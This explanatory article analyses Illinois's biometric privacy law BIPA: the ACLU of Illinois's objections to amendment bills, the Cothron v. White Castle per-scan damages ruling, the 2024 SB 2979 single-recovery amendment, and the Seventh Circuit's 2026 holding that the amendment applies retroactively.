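The ACLU of Illinois gave lawmakers a fact sheet that sorted the 2021 bills into seven threats.

| Threat | The ACLU of Illinois's objection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ending private suits | Companies would face no effective enforcement | HB 560 |
| A right to cure | Companies could break the law and escape liability by stopping within 30 days | SB 56 |
| An exception for employers | Workers could not hold employers liable for careless or unlawful collection | HB 1764 |
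| Redefining injury | People would have to prove a further injury, although losing control of their data is already one | HB 3112 |
| Reducing damages | Companies could easily afford to pay for violations | HB 559 |
| Narrowing the definition of biometric information | Companies could misuse templates and other data left outside the law | HB 559 |
| Gutting the law entirely | People would lose all protection for their biometric data | HB 3304 |

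The fact sheet classifies the bills roughly. It lists HB 559 and SB 56 as ending private suits, though both let people sue in some circumstances. It lists only HB 3112 as redefining injury, though HB 1764 also required actual harm.

### Would a cure period remove the incentive to comply?

The ACLU called the right to cure a "get out of jail free card". Dana's gym, for example, risked $2 million in damages for failing to get releases. If SB 56 had passed and a court had accepted late consent forms as a cure, the gym could have waited for a complaint, handed out the forms within 30 days and paid no fixed damages for the earlier scans. It would have had little financial reason to ask for consent from the start.

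That reasoning holds only if the company knows the law. Cunningham's nursing home did not, and damages cannot deter a company that has never heard of the rule, but they can give lawyers and time clock vendors a reason to tell the company about it. Warning letters are also useless against secret scanning, because people who don't know they are being scanned don't know to send one.

SB 56 would still have given companies a strong reason to act once they received a letter. HB 559 would have weakened that reason, because a company that ignored the letter would usually have owed little beyond legal fees. The ACLU's objection is therefore right about compliance before a complaint and, under HB 559, largely right about compliance afterward. A cure period limited to late paperwork, such as a missing retention policy, would have done less damage, but neither bill included that limit.

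NPR Illinois (2024) reported that critics still wanted a cure period after both bills failed, arguing that no data breach had led to the theft of anyone's biometrics.

### Could agencies do the job?

The ACLU of Illinois said that government agencies were "not positioned to punish violations", particularly massive ones. Its 2018 brief had argued for private suits more generally, saying that Congress had often given people more power to sue while agencies lost money and did less enforcement, and that private plaintiffs brought 95% of antitrust cases. The antitrust figure shows how much enforcement can come from private suits, but it doesn't measure how well an Illinois agency would enforce a biometric law.

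An agency has some advantages, since it can pass over trivial violations and earns no fee from a settlement. But HB 560 would have left the agencies poorly equipped to enforce the law. It set no penalty for the Department of Labor to impose on employers and provided no money for investigators. The one-year limit would have been especially hard for the attorney general to meet, because the office would have had to discover a secret face scanning system and act on it within a year of the violation.

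The ACLU's brief described private suits as a complement to public regulation, which suggests that lawmakers could let the attorney general enforce BIPA while keeping the right to sue. HB 560 and HB 1764 proposed only to replace private suits with enforcement by the attorney general.

### Later bills

By May 2024, the ACLU of Illinois was opposing five more bills. HB 5635 combined a cure period with exceptions for security, time clocks and locks. SB 3319 would have exempted businesses with five or fewer employees. The ACLU objected that it takes only one person to collect someone's biometrics without permission, which is true but does not address the concern that damages could ruin a very small firm.

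Lawmakers proposed similar exceptions in the next Illinois General Assembly. *HB2838* would waive certain requirements for security purposes and exempt some time clocks and locks that store a mathematical version of a biometric. It went back to the Rules Committee in March 2026. Senator Chris Balkema introduced a near copy, *SB3122*, in February 2026. *SB3856* (2026) defines security to include preventing retail theft, which could let shops scan customers' faces without the usual consent.

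The ACLU of Illinois has no documented position on these three bills, though it opposed much the same exceptions in 2024. Congress could also override BIPA through preemption, by passing a federal privacy law that displaces state laws on the same subject.

The ACLU of Illinois' documented biometric campaign in 2026 concerns the police, whose use of biometrics BIPA does not cover. The group's *HB 5521* supports a bill to restrict how state and local law enforcement use face recognition and similar systems.

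## The 2024 amendment that ended damages for every scan

In August 2024, after years of failed bills, Illinois amended BIPA so that a person whom a company scans repeatedly without consent can recover damages only once. The change, Senate Bill 2979, responded to a 2023 ruling by the Illinois Supreme Court that every scan was a separate violation. Several of the state's main business groups opposed the bill because they thought it did too little. The ACLU of Illinois ended up taking no position on it.

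### White Castle's fingerprint scans

Latrina Cothron began working for the fast food chain White Castle in 2004 and became a restaurant manager. Soon after she started, the company began requiring workers to scan a finger to open their pay stubs and work computers. An outside vendor checked each scan. According to her complaint, as summarized in the Illinois Supreme Court's opinion in *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), White Castle did not ask for her consent until 2018, about ten years after BIPA took effect.

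White Castle replied that she had sued too late because any violation happened in 2008, with the first scan after BIPA took effect. Cothron answered that each scan was a new violation and that she could still sue over the recent ones. The fight over per-scan damages began with this dispute about the deadline. The federal appeals court in Chicago, the Seventh Circuit, found both readings reasonable and asked the Illinois Supreme Court to choose.

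On February 17, 2023, the justices ruled 4–3 for Cothron. Justice Elizabeth Rochford wrote that White Castle's system had to capture the finger again at each scan to compare it with a stored fingerprint. She also pointed out that White Castle had first taken Cothron's print before BIPA existed, so the 2008 scan that it treated as the only possible violation was itself a routine login. If that login counted as a collection, the later ones did too. She held that each transmission to the vendor was also a separate violation, because BIPA covers any way a company may "otherwise disseminate" the data.

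Justice David Overstreet, dissenting, argued that a company obtains a worker's fingerprint, and the worker loses control of it, only once, however often she logs in. Telling someone your middle name repeatedly, he wrote, discloses it only the first time. He also thought the ruling rewarded delay, since a worker who waited to sue would collect for more scans. He thought it could punish less culpable companies more harshly, since a company that deliberately sold a fingerprint might owe $5,000, while an employer that used the same fingerprint for logins might owe hundreds or thousands of times as much.

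Rochford had the better argument about collection, because the scanner captures the worker's fingerprint again at each login. Overstreet was more convincing about disclosure, because a vendor that already has the fingerprint learns little from receiving it again.

White Castle estimated that a class of up to 9,500 current and former workers could win more than $17 billion. The majority answered that courts must apply clear wording even when the results are harsh. But it noted that a winning plaintiff "may" recover damages under BIPA, which seemed to let judges award less. It also found no sign in the law that legislators wanted to destroy businesses, and suggested that the legislature "make clear its intent regarding the assessment of damages".

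This gave trial judges discretion but no standard for using it. When the court refused to rehear the case in July 2023, the same three dissenters complained that nobody could predict whether a company would owe nothing or be ruined. They pointed to a case against the railroad BNSF, in which a jury had found 45,600 violations, one for each truck driver in the class, and the judge had set damages at $228 million. The drivers' lawyers wanted the court to count 136,800 violations, which would have tripled the award to $684 million.

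Thirteen business groups filed briefs supporting White Castle. EPIC, worker advocates and a trial lawyers' association supported Cothron. The Illinois Supreme Court's list of groups that filed briefs does not include the ACLU, which had filed them in *Rosenbach* and *Patel*.

### A first attempt in 2023

Senator Bill Cunningham, who had sponsored the 2018 bill prompted by a nursing home's time clocks, took up the court's suggestion. On May 19, 2023, the day legislators were due to adjourn, he filed an amendment to House Bill 3811. It would have limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection of the same data by the same method, and raised damages by half, from $1,000 to $1,500 for a negligent violation.

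Business groups attacked the proposal at once. A coalition that included the Illinois Chamber of Commerce, the Illinois Manufacturers' Association and TechNet, a technology trade group, said in a statement that the proposal would increase damages and undermine months of negotiations (Miller, 2023, *Dems' BIPA change assailed by business groups*).

The proposal would have allowed lower damages than *Cothron* did for anyone scanned more than once. A worker scanned 1,000 times could have claimed $1,500 instead of $1 million. The coalition's complaint makes more sense if companies expected to settle for roughly one payment per worker, as White Castle later did. They would then have cared more about a higher payment than about a limit on sums they never expected to pay.

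Besides a limit on damages, the coalition wanted a requirement to prove actual harm, a cure period, a one-year deadline for suing and permission to use biometrics for security. The ACLU of Illinois had opposed proposals similar to all four in 2021. The one-year deadline had become more urgent for companies because the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers*, also in 2023, that people had five years to sue under BIPA. The amendment to HB 3811 did not pass.

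### The text and the votes

Cunningham filed SB 2979 on January 31, 2024. It kept the single recovery but left the damages at $1,000 and $5,000. The synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB2979* (2024) describes one other change, which allows people to sign a written release electronically.

Under the amendment, a company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method commits only one violation of the consent rule, and the person can get "at most, one recovery". A similar limit applies when a company repeatedly discloses the same data to the same recipient.

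Under these conditions, a person may still recover damages more than once. A store that takes both a customer's fingerprint and a scan of her face has collected two different identifiers, and an employer that sends a worker's fingerprint to two vendors has disclosed it to two recipients. The limits apply only to collection and disclosure, so they do not cover repeated sales of someone's data.

The Senate passed the bill 46–13 on April 11, and the House passed it unchanged, 81–30, on May 16. The governor signed it on August 2, 2024, and it took effect immediately, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of SB 2979* (2024).

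The Illinois General Assembly's *House Committee Roll Call* (2024) records that the House Judiciary–Civil Committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 5, the same count as for HB 559 in 2021. The five opponents were all Republicans, whereas those in 2021 were Democrats. Some Republicans supported the bill, including Senators John Curran and Jil Tracy, who voted against it in committee but for it on the Senate floor.

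### What the change is worth

In the Illinois Chamber's example from *Rosenbach*, a worker scans a finger at a time clock 1,000 times in a year. The table shows the most that she could recover, and the most that 9,500 workers like her could recover together.

| Claim | Counting every scan | One recovery per person |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, collection only | $1 million | $1,000 |
| One worker, collection and disclosure to a vendor | $2 million | $2,000 |
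| 9,500 workers, collection only | $9.5 billion | $9.5 million |
| 9,500 workers, collection and disclosure to a vendor | $19 billion | $19 million |

The figures apply when a negligent employer never got consent, used one finger and one vendor for each worker, and was sued within the five-year limit, and the judge awarded the full amount. If the employer acted recklessly or intentionally, every figure is five times as large, so the last row becomes $95 billion and $95 million.

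White Castle's own estimate of $17 billion works out to about $1.8 million per worker. At $5,000 a violation, each worker would reach that amount after about 360 violations, which wouldn't require years of logging in.

White Castle settled for $9.4 million, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Hundreds of bills pass including changes to states biometric data privacy law*. Ann Williams, the bill's House sponsor, stressed during the floor debate that the settlement was in the millions. It comes to about $990 for each of the 9,500 workers before lawyers' fees, close to the $1,000 the law sets for a single negligent violation.

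White Castle reached this settlement in spring 2024, before SB 2979 became law, so even under the old rule the $17 billion figure was a poor guide to what it would pay. But the threat of a huge award may still have affected the negotiations, and a small company couldn't count on a judge to reduce its damages. With one recovery per worker, the 20-worker business in the Chamber's example would owe $20,000 instead of $100 million.

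The limit helps a company much less when it has scanned millions of people. Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, reported that a class action against Apple could go ahead after the Seventh Circuit refused to hear the company's appeal against class certification. At $5,000 per person, 6.5 million people could account for the $32.5 billion without anyone recovering twice.

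### Business groups against, the ACLU of Illinois neutral

People and groups can file a witness slip, a form that records whether they support an Illinois bill, oppose it or take no position. *BIPA-PROCEDURE-DAMAGES* (2024), a page on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, lists the slips filed on SB 2979.

Khadine Bennett filed witness slips on the bill for the ACLU of Illinois. For the Senate Judiciary Committee's March 12 hearing, she registered once as a proponent and once with no position. For the House committee's May 1 hearing, she registered only with no position. None of the slips lists the group as an opponent.

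The two Senate slips conflict, and the list does not show which came first. The conflict may not mean much, since one private citizen is listed as both a proponent and an opponent at the same hearing. The group's later position is clearer. A fact sheet from the ACLU of Illinois (2024), dated a week after the House hearing, has a section headed "A No Position BIPA Amendment". The section almost certainly refers to SB 2979, which was then awaiting a House vote, because it discusses *Cothron*, the $17 billion estimate and the court's request for clarification.

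It would therefore be wrong to say that the ACLU of Illinois fought the 2024 amendment. The single proponent slip is too little evidence that it supported the amendment, given the three signs of neutrality from the same time or later.

The main business groups, by contrast, registered against the amendment. They included the Illinois and Chicagoland chambers of commerce and the state associations for manufacturers, retailers, hotels and truckers. About 20 people also opposed it in the Senate on their own behalf.

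The business groups thought the bill was too weak. Capitol News Illinois reported that an industry coalition objected especially because the bill would not help companies already facing lawsuits. Data center advocates worried that a data center could be liable for storing biometrics that its customers had collected unlawfully. In the House debate, Representative Jeff Keicher asked how an employer could use a thumbprint clock without breaking the law, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Illinois Chamber opposes several measures headed for Pritzker's desk* (2024). BIPA already allowed such a clock with notice and a signature, and SB 2979, which Keicher voted for, made the signature easier to get.

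TechNet and the Technology and Manufacturing Association supported SB 2979 in both committees, although TechNet had opposed the 2023 proposal. The Illinois Health Care Association registered in favor in the Senate, and the vehicle camera companies Lytx and Samsara did so in the House. Businesses were therefore divided over whether to accept a limit on damages without the other changes they had asked for.

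### Does neutrality fit with the ACLU's earlier objections?

The ACLU of Illinois listed reduced damages as one of seven threats to BIPA in its 2021 fact sheet. SB 2979 cut the maximum damages by far more than half for almost any worker who used a fingerprint time clock, so on its face it looks like the kind of bill the group had warned about.

But HB 559, the fact sheet's example, would have given nothing to a worker who could not prove a financial loss. Under SB 2979, she can still sue on her own and claim the fixed sums without proving further harm, and the company has no cure period. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Limiting Damages Applies Retroactively* (2024), a law firm's article updated after the court ruling, says companies must still meet the duties on notice, consent and data retention.

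The ACLU's positions on the two bills are compatible. It opposed a bill that would have removed the financial reason to comply, and stayed neutral on one that weakened that reason but kept a fixed payment for every person. Its argument in *Rosenbach* was also about whether one violation was enough to sue, and did not depend on how many violations a person could claim.

Part of the 2021 objection does apply to SB 2979, however. Once a company has scanned a worker unlawfully, scanning the same finger again adds nothing to her damages. Before *Cothron* reached the Illinois Supreme Court, the Seventh Circuit had warned that companies would have little reason to correct their conduct if later violations had no consequences. Overstreet replied that a court could order the company to stop, and that the company would owe damages to every new worker it hired. His reply is persuasive for an employer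 with high turnover, but weaker for a small firm with a stable staff, which might decide to risk owing $20,000.

### Do the limits apply to old cases?

SB 2979 has no provision on whether it applies to lawsuits filed before August 2024. Under Illinois law, the answer depends on whether a change is substantive (it alters people's rights and duties) or procedural (it alters how courts enforce them). Courts can apply procedural changes to pending cases, and Illinois treats changes to remedies as procedural.

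Most trial judges thought the change was substantive. Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Certifies Interlocutory Appeal To Seventh Circuit* reports that an overwhelming majority of rulings in Chicago's federal court and the Illinois state courts went against retroactivity. The amendment's wording gave the judges some support, because it says a company has committed "a single violation", which sounds like a change to what counts as breaking the law.

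*7th Circuit Confirms BIPA Amendment Has Retroactive Application* (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2026) describes the three cases that reached the appeals court together. In the lead case, a truck driver named Reginald Clay had sued Union Pacific over fingerprint scans at its facilities. In another, the judge noted that awarding damages for every scan could put the defendants out of business. In the third, a judge first applied the amendment's limit on damages to a worker named John Gregg, but changed his mind four months later.

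The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the Illinois Chamber sought to support Union Pacific in *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Union Pacific v. Clay Seventh Circuit*. The railroad argued that the amendment's limit on damages covered Clay's case. This position was awkward for the business side because the industry coalition had complained in 2024 that the bill was not retroactive. But a lobby's reading of a bill is poor evidence of legislators' intent, and the Seventh Circuit decided the case on the amendment's text.

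On April 1, 2026, the three-judge panel unanimously ruled for the companies. Chief Judge Michael Brennan reasoned that legislators had amended section 20, which covers what a person can recover, but not section 15, which sets out a company's duties. He read the phrase "at most, one recovery" as being about remedies. He also saw no conflict with *Cothron*, because the court in that case had not interpreted section 20 and had expressed concern about excessive damages.

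The panel also rejected a constitutional objection, holding that people have no established right to a particular remedy under Illinois law and that the amendment lowered the penalties for companies rather than raising them. This is a sound answer to the claim of unfairness, since Clay could still sue over the same conduct. The phrase "a single violation" is harder to dismiss, and another court could reasonably give it more weight.

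The Seventh Circuit was predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* points out. The decision binds federal trial courts in Illinois but not state courts. Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* noted that no Illinois appellate court had yet addressed the question. Lawyers nevertheless expect the decision to lower settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

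If a company persuades a federal court to apply the limit retroactively, the case may no longer qualify to be heard there. When the judge in Gregg's case first applied the limit, Gregg's claim fell below the $75,000 that federal courts require for many suits between people and companies from different states. If such a case moves to a state court, the judge there can decide retroactivity afresh. For now, damages for the same set of old fingerprint scans could be $1,000 in one court and $1 million in another.

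The ruling has not stopped suits over workplace scans. In October 2026, Bilyk reported that potentially thousands of truck drivers could go ahead with a class action against Union Pacific, which had tried to rely on BIPA's exemption for government contractors (*State contractor exemption doesn’t shield UP from truckers’ IL fingerprint scan suit*).
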